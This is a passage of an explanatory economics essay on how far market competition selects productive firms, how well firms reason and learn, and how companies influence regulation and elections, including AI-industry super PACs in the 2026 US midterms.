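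The 2015 study lacked the detailed data to test this idea, but other research gives it some support. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri cite a study of compact cars in Germany by Cantner, Krüger and Söllner. It compared the quality and price of individual models and found that the better ones gained market share, as the replicator equation predicts. A firm's suppliers and customers can also make selection harder to see. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, argue that a firm's performance depends partly on the competitiveness of the other firms that help make the final product. Wharf Paints could be the best paint company in the country and still shrink because the boatyards it supplies are losing orders to foreign ones.

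Improvement within firms may itself be a response to competition. If Tom buys better mixers because he is afraid the company will close, the formula counts the whole gain as within-firm improvement. Statistics Canada (2026) reports on a study of nearly all Canadian firms from 2000 to 2019, which measured competition by firms' pricing power, how strongly their profits depend on costs, and how concentrated the market is. Stronger competition generally went with faster growth in labour productivity. The link may not be causal, and a manager who improves a firm out of fear differs from Alchian's drivers, who never change course. But the finding suggests that competition can matter a great deal even when market shares barely move.

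### What persistent productivity gaps mean

In the average British industry in the four-country study, a firm one standard deviation above the mean was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. These gaps also last for years. Foster and colleagues found that a factory's productivity advantage shrinks by about 20% to 25% a year, so between a quarter and a third of it remains after five years.

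The size of the gaps between firms doesn't tell us how strong selection is. Weak selection would leave stragglers in place, but gaps could also persist under strong selection if innovators kept opening new ones as fast as competition closed the old. Selection also needs lasting differences to work on, as the Price equation shows. And some of the gap reflects differences in prices and products rather than inefficiency. Better evidence that selection is weak is that firms at the top of their industry, with an advantage that lasts for years, don't reliably outgrow the others.

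Recent Canadian evidence shows the same thing for a different measure of growth. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used corporate tax records to compare firms' labour productivity with the growth of their fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Growth rose with productivity up to a point and then fell, so the most productive firms added to their assets more slowly than firms in the middle. This pattern implies that an industry will grow more slowly on average if its firms spread out towards both extremes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in the spread of productivity lowers an industry's growth rate by 0.06 percentage points.

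This fits poorly with the idea that capital flows to the best firms, though fixed assets are only one sign of growth. A very productive paint company might expand by licensing its recipe to other manufacturers instead of building another factory.

Some firms may grow large because they are easy to expand, even if they are not especially productive. For example, a burger chain with ordinary kitchens and an excellent training manual can outgrow a much better restaurant that depends on one chef. *Scalable versus Productive Technologies* separates a firm's productivity from its scalability, meaning how much its output rises when it increases all its inputs. Differences in scalability account for roughly two thirds of the variation in firm size within industries, and differences in productivity account for the rest. Productivity rises with revenue across most firms but falls sharply among the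 very largest, while scalability keeps rising.

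## How intelligent firms are and how they learn

Firms that stay far less productive than their competitors for years either don't know how to do better or fail to act on what they know. This is surprising if corporations are already superintelligent, as some people argue.

Organisational intelligence here means how well a firm performs across the tasks it faces. A firm's intelligence can vary widely from one task to another. Comparing the firm with its best member working alone helps show whether organising people adds anything.

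### Speed, breadth and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a mind could surpass human minds. It could work faster, combine many minds, or think better thoughts than any human can. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, concludes that corporations come closest to the second kind, "collective superintelligence". They still fall short of it, because Bostrom reserved the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

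Suppose Wharf Paints has 600 possible recipes for a new primer. A chemist can prepare two test panels a week, and each panel must then spend eight weeks in salt water. With n chemists, the last result arrives after

300 ÷ n + 8 weeks.

One chemist would need 308 weeks, or almost six years. Twenty would need 23 weeks, and 300 would need nine. But no number of chemists could finish in less than eight weeks, just as no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. Hiring more people lets a company do more things at once, but it doesn't speed up the steps that have to happen in order.

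Now suppose that every panel blisters because of a chemical reaction that nobody has described. If understanding it takes an unusual mind, twenty competent chemists may be no more likely to understand it than one. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to come up with general relativity. A company can try to hire an Einstein, and a big company is more likely to employ one already, but the quality of the thinking then comes from that person rather than from the organisation.

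### Airliners and board games

Robert Miles contrasts designing rockets with playing strategy games. The key difference is whether the work can be divided into parts. Airliner design can be, because the engineers who design the wing need to know how much the engine weighs and where it attaches, but not how its turbine blades stay cool. Once the teams agree on how the parts fit together, they can work at the same time, and each can test its own part.

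A firm cannot usefully split a game of Go among its employees, because a stone in one corner can decide a fight in another. Whoever picks the next move needs to understand the whole board. In 2010, when the best human players could still beat any computer, Microsoft's strongest player would probably have lost to the world champion even with the whole company helping.

Colleagues can still help by checking ideas and suggesting moves, and a famous chess game tested how much this helps. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, played over the internet against tens of thousands of people, who discussed each move and then voted on it. Kasparov won, so even with plenty of time to think, the team did not outplay him. It may well have played better than its own best member would have alone. A single game can't settle how much the discussion helped, but it does show that the help had limits.

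Much of a company's strategy, like a game of Go, can't easily be divided among specialists the way the design of an airliner can. For example, whether Wharf Paints should start selling in Norway depends on its costs, loans and spare capacity, and on how Norwegian rivals would respond, and someone has to weigh these together. A company might therefore make much better paint than any of its employees could alone, yet choose its markets no better than its chief executive would alone.

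### Groups in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since at least 1932, when Marjorie Shaw gave people puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a boat that holds two. Groups of four solved more puzzles than individuals did. But a group of four has four chances of including someone who could have solved the puzzle alone, so this doesn't show that working together helped.

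In 1955 Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon proposed a stricter benchmark, known as "truth wins". If one person solves a puzzle with probability p, a group of r people should solve it with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^r.

If 30% of individuals can solve a puzzle, 51% of pairs and 76% of groups of four should solve it, provided the group always adopts the right answer when a member finds it. Real groups usually do worse because some members leave the work to others and talking takes time.

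Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, found an exception in a game that works roughly as follows. Wharf Paints is the only company selling marine paint in its region, and a rival is thinking of entering the market. The rival would make money if Wharf Paints' costs are high and lose money if they are low, but it can see only how much paint Wharf Paints produces. Low-cost companies normally produce more, so a high-cost company can bluff by producing as much as a low-cost one would.

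Most players were undergraduates at Ohio State University, and they played alone or in pairs that communicated by instant message. In the easiest version of the game, the rival stays out if it can't tell which kind of company it faces, so bluffing works. Pairs bluffed somewhat more than individuals, but fell well short of the truth-wins benchmark.

In a harder version, the rival enters if it can't tell whether the company's costs are high or low. To keep the rival out, a low-cost company has to produce so much that a high-cost company would lose money by copying it. Pairs did match the benchmark in this version, and sometimes beat it, but part of their lead arose because the rivals they faced made clever play more rewarding. Once Cooper and Kagel allowed for this, pairs generally matched the benchmark without beating it.

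The biggest difference appeared when students who had learned the easy version switched to the hard one. Individuals did slightly worse than beginners, as if what they had learned got in their way. Pairs did better than beginners, and for the first 16 games after the switch they beat the benchmark even after the same allowance.

The messages help explain why. Early on, many players looked for the biggest number in their own column of the payoff table and ignored the rival. Their play improved when someone asked what the rival would conclude from seeing their output. One person can easily explain this insight to another, and pairs that had it could apply it to the new game.

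Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, reviewed 25 years of such experiments and concluded that groups usually play closer to what game theory predicts for rational, selfish players. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero. Groups and individuals start with similar guesses, but groups' guesses fall faster in later rounds, and larger groups learn faster than smaller ones.

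Being more rational in this sense doesn't always lead to better results. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Groups betray more often than individuals, partly because members encourage each other to be selfish and partly because they expect the other group to be greedy. Two groups can therefore end up poorer than two individuals who trusted each other. But groups earn more than individuals in games where everyone gains by coordinating.

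Outside games, the evidence is mixed. Groups are less overconfident than individuals and less inclined to believe they knew the outcome all along. But they are more likely to keep putting money into a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. Some experiments found that groups overbid more in auctions, while one on company takeovers found that they made better bids.

These results apply most directly to a small board or team of managers, which the experiments roughly imitate. They suggest that members of such a group would notice a rival's likely response sooner if they discussed it than if each thought about it alone. The results are much weaker evidence about a company of 10,000 people. The students in a pair saw the same information and shared the same payoffs, whereas employees may know things that the board doesn't and may gain by keeping them to themselves. Companies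 also have advantages that the students lacked, such as the ability to choose experts and give them months to work on a problem.

### Bidding for electricity in Texas

Researchers usually can't tell how good a company's decisions are, because they can't work out its best option without knowing its costs. Electricity is an exception. Most Texas power companies sell nearly all their output under contracts, but in 2001 the state also opened an auction to handle last-minute changes in demand. Each company lists how much extra power it would supply, or how far it would cut production, at each price. The grid operator then finds the price that balances supply and demand, and everyone trades at that price.

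Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, used fuel prices and plant records to calculate the most profitable bids for 35 companies between September 2001 and January 2003. They scored each company as

(actual profit − profit from staying out) ÷ (best possible profit − profit from staying out).

| Company | Most it could gain by bidding, per hour | Share it achieved |
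|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| Brownsville | $343 | 50% |
| Bryan | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| BP Energy | $994 | 14% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe | $2,380 | 6% |

Twenty-two of the 35 companies achieved less than 20%, and two would have done better to stay out. Companies with more to gain generally scored higher, but size doesn't fully explain the scores. TXU, the largest company in the market, scored only half as high as Reliant, while Brownsville and Bryan, which came second and third, are small utilities owned by their cities. City-owned utilities did at least as well as investor-owned ones of similar size, so profit-seeking shareholders don't seem to be what makes a company good at earning profit.

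Most of the low scorers asked too much for their power. On one evening in May 2002, Guadalupe could produce extra power for $28 a megawatt-hour but would not sell any until the price reached $33, so at $31 it would have passed up a profit of $3 on each megawatt-hour. It also would not cut production until the price fell to $11, even though at $15 it could have saved $13 a megawatt-hour by buying power to meet its contracts instead of generating it.

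Companies could have bid well by following a simple rule. Hortaçsu and Puller tested one in which a company assumes its rivals will bid as they did three days earlier and chooses the best response. Every company could get the information it needed to do this. The rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for perfect bidding. Even Reliant would have earned more by following it.

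Hortaçsu and Puller thought that the smaller companies might have been right not to bother bidding well. One trader told them that even a basic bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, or about $114 an hour. That would explain why Denton, which could gain at most $31 an hour, bid badly, but it is a poor explanation for Guadalupe. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) estimated that the companies they studied could each gain between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year by bidding well instead of staying out, which looks like enough to pay for a trading desk. These estimates are probably too high because they treat every hour of the year like a busy early evening. But they would have to be several times too high for the cost of a trading desk to explain most companies' behavior.

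Hortaçsu and colleagues suggest instead that companies differ in how far they think ahead. In their model, the least sophisticated companies ignore their rivals' strategies. Companies one level up assume that all their rivals do this, and companies at higher levels allow for a mixture of less sophisticated rivals. Similarly, the Ohio students did badly until they considered the other side. Size was the best predictor of a company's level, and its managers' education mattered less. The model predicts bids well, though that doesn't mean anyone at these companies reasons in such steps.

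The two studies also differ on learning. Hortaçsu and Puller found that scores rose by about three percentage points every 100 days, which they considered slow. The later study found no substantial improvement, and companies offered about as much power in the second year as in the first. Several companies had told Hortaçsu and Puller that they lacked the resources to check how well their past bids had done. Companies have little reason to correct mistakes if they never find out what those mistakes cost. Competition didn't remove the weak bidders either, since only one of the companies in the later study had been sold by 2005.

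The auction was a small part of these companies' business, and they may have handled their contracts much better. But their mistakes in the auction raised the overall cost of production, because when a company asks too much for a cheap plant's power, a more expensive plant has to run instead. Hortaçsu and Puller estimated that production in the auction cost 27% more than necessary. They attributed about four fifths of the excess to weak bidding by the less strategic companies, and the rest to the better bidders' deliberate use of their market power. Because of gaps in the data, they could calculate this for only 62 of 220 evenings.

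### One price for every shop

Large firms also miss opportunities to increase their profits. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow reported in 2019 that many American retail chains forgo profit by charging nearly the same prices in all their branches, although some branches serve much richer customers than others.

Suppose Wharf Paints opens two shops, and each tin costs it £10. At a price of p pounds, the shop by the yacht club sells 80 − 2p tins a week and the shop by the fishing harbour sells 60 − 2p. The best prices are £25 at the yacht club and £20 at the harbour, which together earn a profit of £650 a week. If the company charges the same price at both shops, the best price is £22.50, which earns £625, about 4% less, and the fishermen pay £2.50 more per tin.

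A loss of 4% is easy to overlook, since the shops are profitable and nobody sees what they would have earned at other prices. The single price may not even be a mistake. It is the better choice if yacht owners would be angry to find the same tin for £5 less across town, or if running two price lists costs more than £25 a week. So uniform pricing is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the Texas bids, where customers had no brand to resent and a simple rule would have done better. Hortaçsu and colleagues also mention a field experiment in which car rental companies were able to raise their profits by charging less for cars with higher mileage and keeping their cars for longer, and their earlier practice is harder to excuse.

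### Why didn't firms adopt better practices sooner?

Well-managed firms tend to be more productive, but good management may not be the reason, because profitable firms can also afford better managers. In *Does management matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested whether management improves performance by giving free consulting on it to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms and comparing them with a control group. The experiment covered only 28 plants in 17 firms (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) because intensive consulting is expensive.

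Plants that adopted the recommended practices raised their productivity by 17% in the first year. They made better cloth, wasted less effort and kept less stock. Within three years, the firms that received the advice had opened more plants.

In an early version of the paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) explain that many firms had not adopted these profitable practices because they didn't know the practices existed or how much difference they would make. A manager who has never seen a factory record its defects may think faulty cloth is unavoidable. Competition did not quickly drive out badly managed firms, because new firms found it hard to enter the industry and well-managed ones found it hard to grow.

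In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) report that nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. These firms knew about the practices and had seen them work, so ignorance can't explain why they dropped them. The most common reasons included managers leaving and directors having too little time. Some of the practices may not have been worth keeping, in which case dropping them was a sign of learning. But if a practice disappears because one manager has left, the firm never really learned it. Many of these practices did not survive changes of staff, as routines in Nelson and Winter's sense are supposed to.

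Still, the plants that had received the advice remained better managed than the control plants and, according to the working-paper version of the follow-up, still performed better. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of business support, reports a 26.7% gain in looms per employee, which came largely from the plants employing fewer people. This measure is cruder than the one behind the original 17%, since it counts machines rather than cloth.

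Many of the practices spread to other plants owned by the same firms, but few spread to other firms in the study. An owner with two factories can send a manager from one to the other and order the second to adopt the same practices. The imitation that Alchian expected between firms is much harder when the cause of success is records kept inside another firm.

### When a firm does better than its best member

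Knowledge can be just as hard to move within a firm. Suppose the board of Wharf Paints is choosing between two pigment suppliers. All three directors know three good points about the first supplier. The second has five equally good points, but Ruth knows only two of them, Imran knows another two and Joan knows the fifth. Each director therefore arrives at the meeting preferring the first supplier, although together they know enough to see that the second is better.

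A group should beat its best member in this case, since no director could find the right answer alone. But Kugler and colleagues report that groups spend too much of their time on what most members already know, and regard people as more competent when they repeat such information. The board will probably discuss the first supplier's three advantages and sign a contract with that supplier.

The problem may be worse when knowledge has to travel up. *The UFAI among us*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that corporations are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up. The essay offers no data, but the incentives make this plausible. Employees have to listen when a manager sets a sales target, but the manager may resent a clerk who says it is impossible. A company could get around this by letting employees bet anonymously on whether a project will finish on time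 and using the odds as a forecast. Few companies do, perhaps because the forecasts would embarrass the managers who approved the projects.

A firm is therefore most likely to outperform its best member when it can divide the work and easily recognise a good result, such as a primer that comes out of salt water without blisters. Nobody has to argue that the primer works, and the chemist who made it need not be senior. Entering the Norwegian market gives no such clear result for years. On that decision, the company can at best do somewhat better than Ruth would alone, if a colleague spots a mistake in her reasoning. It will do worse if she is right and her colleagues outvote her, or if the board won't drop the plan because it has already spent £80,000 on it.

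## How firms influence politics

Suppose the government proposes to ban the solvent in Wharf Paints' best-selling primer. The company can develop a new recipe, or it can try to persuade the government to drop the ban. Theories of market selection mostly leave out the second option, in which a company tries to change its conditions instead of adapting to them. Alchian's travellers, for example, could not change which road had petrol.

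Biologists call it "niche construction" when organisms modify their own and each other's surroundings and so change what natural selection favours. Examples in *An introduction to niche construction theory* include nests, burrows and the shade that plants cast. *DNA Dispose, but Subjects Decide. Learning and the Extended Synthesis* describes beavers, whose dams give them new resources and shelter from predators. The effects can outlast the animals that cause them. Earthworms change the structure and chemistry of soil, and later worms live in the soil that earlier ones left behind. *Evolution of Complex Niche-Constructing Behaviors and Ecological Inheritance of Adaptive Structures* calls this "ecological inheritance".

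A law can outlast the company that lobbied for it, much as a dam can outlast the beaver that built it. If Ruth of Wharf Paints persuades the council to require a licence for making paint, the requirement may stay in force long after the company has closed and apply to companies founded later. Unlike the beaver, though, Ruth needs the council's approval, and her rivals can ask the council to change its mind.

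Biologists disagree about how much the concept of niche construction adds. The sceptics and the advocate in *The Niche Construction Perspective* agree that standard evolutionary theory already includes the idea that organisms change their environments, but the advocate argues that people who think in the standard way often overlook it. Overlooking how firms change their environments would be a serious mistake, because a company that survives by changing the rules may be no better at making its product than the companies that closed.

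### Ways to influence a government

Lobbying is paid work to influence lawmakers or officials. Wharf Paints' lobbyist might show officials how long it takes to develop a primer without the solvent. The officials need this information and the company has it, but the company has a reason to exaggerate the time.

Campaign money can help a friendly candidate win, or earn the goodwill of a candidate who would have won anyway. American law has prohibited corporations from giving directly to federal campaigns since 1907, so their executives and shareholders set up political action committees (PACs) to donate instead.

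A company can also hire people who used to work in government. They know the officials and how those officials make decisions. *The Market for Political Influence* cites evidence that former officials earn a premium as lobbyists, and that the premium disappears when the politicians they are connected to leave office. This suggests that clients pay mainly for the connection, since the lobbyists still know as much about subjects such as tax law after those politicians leave. The prospect of such a job may also influence officials while they are still in government.

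Funding research and charities lets a company support people who may seem more neutral than its own lobbyist.

Finally, a company can threaten to leave. If Wharf Paints employs 200 people in a small town, the council may drop a new charge on waste water because it fears losing the jobs. If the threat works, the company doesn't have to move, and it may not even need to say it aloud. The threat is more believable from a company that rents an office than from one with heavy machinery to move. Studies of political spending miss this influence completely because it involves no payment.

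### Regulation as something firms want

Economists once tended to explain regulation as a way of protecting the public, but Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, it "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now call this "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

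Stigler thought an industry could want four things from a government: money, barriers to new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. He expected industries with enough political power to choose barriers over money. If ten paint companies share a £10 million subsidy, each gets £1 million. But the subsidy attracts newcomers, and once there are twenty companies, each gets only £500,000. A licence that keeps newcomers out avoids this problem. Stigler used the same reasoning to explain why American oil refiners wanted import quotas, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, rather than cash.

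To test the theory, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take business from the railways. If the limits reflected economic interests, they should have been looser where farmers owned many lorries, where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by lorries, and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheeled lorries, and about a quarter for six-wheeled ones. Texas and Louisiana let a lorry carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

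In an essay for ProMarket, Cary Coglianese argues that this evidence is much too thin to support the words "as a rule". Stigler also wrote as if an industry had a single interest, though firms in an industry often want different rules. Soon after the article appeared, the United States abolished much of the regulation that had protected established airlines and trucking companies, and adopted extensive consumer and environmental rules. Coglianese still thinks that Stigler was right about the power of business over regulation, and that reformers should pay attention to regulators' incentives instead of just asking them to be fair.

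### Who pays for the campaign

When several firms want the same law, each would prefer the others to pay to campaign for it. Suppose that stopping a solvent ban is worth £1 million in total to paint makers, and that a campaign would cost £50,000. If there are a hundred equal companies, each would gain £10,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone. If one company has 40% of the market, it would gain £400,000 and could profitably pay for the whole campaign, even though its competitors would benefit for free.

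The public has the same problem on a larger scale. If the solvent does £3 of harm to each of a million households, together they lose three times as much as the industry gains, but few people will spend a day fighting over £3. ProMarket (2021) notes that Stigler took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small, compact groups act together more easily than large, scattered ones.

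Firms often deal with free riders by forming trade associations. An association can offer members-only benefits, such as safety training, and spend part of its membership fees on lobbying. Even so, a few organisations do most of the spending. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, counted 559 American energy firms and associations that reported lobbying in 2007 and 2008. They spent about $608 million, and the top tenth, 55 organisations, accounted for 76% of it. Eight of the 55 were trade associations, and every energy company in the group belonged to at least one.

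The biggest firms don't always get the best terms from government. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler argued that this was because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market.

### A tax holiday worth $62.5 billion

The best-known estimate of what lobbying earns comes from a study of the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The Act gave companies a one-off chance to bring home profits earned abroad and pay tax of just over 5%, instead of the usual 35% (KALW, 2012). *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) found that companies that lobbied for this tax holiday gained more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. Together, the 93 companies it identified spent $282.7 million on lobbying, brought home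 $208 billion and saved $62.5 billion in tax.

Another dollar of lobbying would not necessarily have earned another $220. The calculation attributes the law entirely to lobbying, but Congress might have passed it anyway. Suppose the holiday had a 60% chance of passing without lobbying and a 61% chance with it. The lobbying was then worth 1% of $62.5 billion, or $625 million, about $2.20 for each dollar spent. That is still an excellent investment, but the return is a hundredth of $220.

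Even $2.20 would be an average return, and later spending may return less. A senator's staff may learn something new from the first meeting but probably not from the fiftieth. If the last $1 million of lobbying raised the chance of success by only a thousandth of a percentage point, its expected return was $625,000, and the companies would have done better to keep the money.

The estimated tax saving may also be too high, because companies owed the 35% only if they brought the money home, and many might have left it abroad without the holiday. The example is a law that passed, so the average return on lobbying would be lower if it included the tax breaks that companies lobbied for and didn't get.

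Most of the companies that used the tax holiday appear to have benefited without paying to lobby for it. Of the 476 for which Alexander and colleagues had figures, 383 were not among the identified lobbyists. These 383 brought home about $90 billion, which at the same rate saved them about $27 billion in tax.

### Small changes in the odds

Kang tried to avoid these problems by including policies that failed and estimating what would have happened without lobbying. The study covers 538 energy policies that came before Congress in 2007 and 2008, 45 of which became law. Kang followed individual policies instead of whole bills because lawmakers often move a proposal from one bill to another. For example, a tax credit for solar energy first appeared in an energy bill that failed but later became law as part of the 2008 bank bailout.

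Kang grouped the biggest spenders into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. In Kang's model, the chance that a policy becomes law is

p = (π + F) ÷ (1 + F + A),

where π is its chance without lobbying, F is the influence of the coalitions in favour and A is the influence of those against. Influence rises with spending, but slowly. According to Kang's estimates, doubling a coalition's spending increases its influence by only about 22%.

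On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. Over the 460 policies that at least one coalition lobbied on, this adds up to about a quarter of one policy, or about two at the top of Kang's margin of error. The effect was small partly because about 20% of coalitions' effects cancelled out when they lobbied on opposite sides, but it was small even without opposition.

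Yet Kang estimated that the coalitions earned average returns of 137% to 152%, because the policies were worth so much to them. The average policy was worth about $800 million to the coal coalition, which spent about $290,000 on each policy it lobbied on. The table shows what a coalition could achieve if nobody else lobbied, and how much a policy would need to be worth to justify the spending. The figures for blocking assume the policy would otherwise certainly pass, and those for support assume it would otherwise certainly fail. Lobbying has the most effect in these two cases.

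| Spending | Effect when blocking | Pays if worth more than | Effect when supporting | Pays if worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.12 points | $0.8 million | 0.005 points | $20 million |
| $66,000 | 0.40 points | $17 million | 0.017 points | $390 million |
| $3 million | 1.19 points | $250 million | 0.050 points | $6 billion |

Spending $3 million to cut a policy's chances by about 1.2 percentage points makes sense if blocking it is worth more than $250 million. But if a coalition has already spent $66,000, raising its total to $3 million would cut the policy's chances by only another 0.79 points, so the extra spending makes sense only if blocking the policy is worth more than about $370 million.

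This also explains how the average return can be so high when spending another dollar would earn little. If influence grows with spending as slowly as Kang estimates, a coalition that stops when its last dollar returns one dollar will have received an average of about $3.50 per dollar spent, before the fixed costs of taking part.

However, Kang had to assume that coalitions stop at about that point, because companies report only their total lobbying spending, not the amount for each policy. The high returns therefore depend partly on assuming that firms are good at deciding how much to lobby, and most of the Texas power companies were bad at a much easier problem.

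Lobbying is plausibly more effective at blocking a proposal than at supporting one, because a proposal can fail in a committee, in either chamber or on the president's desk. But the size of the difference is uncertain. The estimate for $3 million spent on blocking has a margin of error that includes zero, and the advantage may disappear with a different formula for influence. Kang also warns that the study begins when a policy reaches Congress. Lobbying may have more influence over which policies get that far.

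Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode found a much larger effect for the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited American greenhouse gas emissions and made companies trade permits to emit. They used a prediction market to estimate how much each company's value would change if the bill passed, and compared this with its lobbying. According to EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, their research suggests that lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by up to 12 percentage points and earned companies an average return of more than 400%. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain (Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*).

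The largest effect on any policy in Kang's data was 0.4 points. Both results may be roughly right, since Kang's average includes hundreds of obscure proposals, while Waxman-Markey was one of the most prominent bills of its time. If so, lobbying usually achieves very little, though it occasionally has a large effect.

### Charities that agree with their donors

Officials know that a paint company will oppose a ban on its solvent, so they may give more weight to a charity that also opposes it. US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before deciding. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared comments from 2003 to 2016 with donations to nonprofits from large companies' foundations.

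In the year after a company donated to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. To account for nonprofits and companies that care about the same subjects, Bertrand and colleagues also compared each pair with itself at other times, and the pattern remained. The agency's discussion of its final decision was closer to what the company had written when a recent recipient of the company's donations had commented on the same rule.

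Corporate donations may buy nonprofits' support. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and began to describe the evidence as "unclear". But companies might instead give to nonprofits that already agree with them, just when a relevant rule comes up. Bertrand and colleagues consider this possible but point out that the timing would have to be very precise.

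Donations can mislead officials even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose eight river charities favour the solvent ban and two oppose it, but none can afford the staff to write a comment. If Wharf Paints funds the two opponents, officials will hear two sincere objections and no support. They could allow for this if they knew about the money, but these donations are hard to trace. In a leaked email about the pesticide Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" to protect the credibility of the information.

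*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may have political motives, an amount 2.5 times what companies' PACs give to campaigns each year.

### What campaign contributions buy

Companies that give money to winning candidates often do well, but this may be because successful companies are better at picking winners. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch avoided this problem by studying close elections, where luck largely decides the winner. If politicians reward their donors, a company's share price should rise when its candidate narrowly wins and fall when its candidate narrowly loses.

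Fowler and his colleagues collected data on nearly 150,000 contributions to candidates in 18,744 American races between 1980 and 2010, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017). A company's value rose by an average of 0.05% when a candidate it had donated to narrowly won, which could easily have been chance. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say they can rule out an average benefit of more than 0.3%.

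This is good evidence that contributions don't usually transform a company's fortunes, but it doesn't show that they are a waste of money. The median company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. A benefit of 0.3% of its value would be worth $3 million, or 800 times its contribution, and the study couldn't have distinguished a slightly smaller benefit from zero.

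Studying close elections also leaves out the politicians whose help might be worth most, such as a powerful committee chair who always wins easily. Fowler and his co-authors partly addressed this by using betting odds for 119 Senate races, including some that weren't close. When a candidate's chances improved during the campaign, the share prices of companies that had donated to that candidate didn't noticeably rise. But this test would also miss a chair whose victory is never in doubt.

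If contributions earn firms nothing, firms may make them because their executives like the candidates. The contributions would then be another example of the perks that Jensen and Meckling described.

### AI companies in the 2026 midterms

The sums were much larger in the American elections of November 2026. Two rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on advertising but can't give money to candidates, tried to influence how Congress will regulate AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on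 condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Figures from NDTV Profit put their combined spending at more than $117 million:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future saw 85% of its candidates win, compared with 59% for Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats, so the difference is not good evidence that its spending was more effective. If its candidates each had an 85% chance without its help, about 41 of the 48 would have won anyway. Sledge's analysis, published a few days before the vote, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

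The contested races give little sign that the money changed results as its donors wanted. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In a Democratic primary in New York, it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. Nobody knows how either race would have gone without the advertising.

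Political donors may not get agreement from a candidate they support, even if the candidate wins. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors opposed.

Spending on safe seats could still make sense if the aim is access to lawmakers rather than changing who wins. NDTV Profit points out that access can help block or weaken a law, which is much easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future stressed that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. The network may therefore get what it wants if Congress does nothing, but that would be weak evidence of its influence, because Congress often does nothing.

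It is also hard to tell how far these are the companies' own goals. Much of the money came from individuals, and Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Krugman could reasonably see this as a fight between rich people who disagree about AI. Stigler might look for a commercial motive on both sides, since strict rules can burden an established company and still protect it from newcomers who can't afford to comply.

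### Do political connections protect firms from competition?

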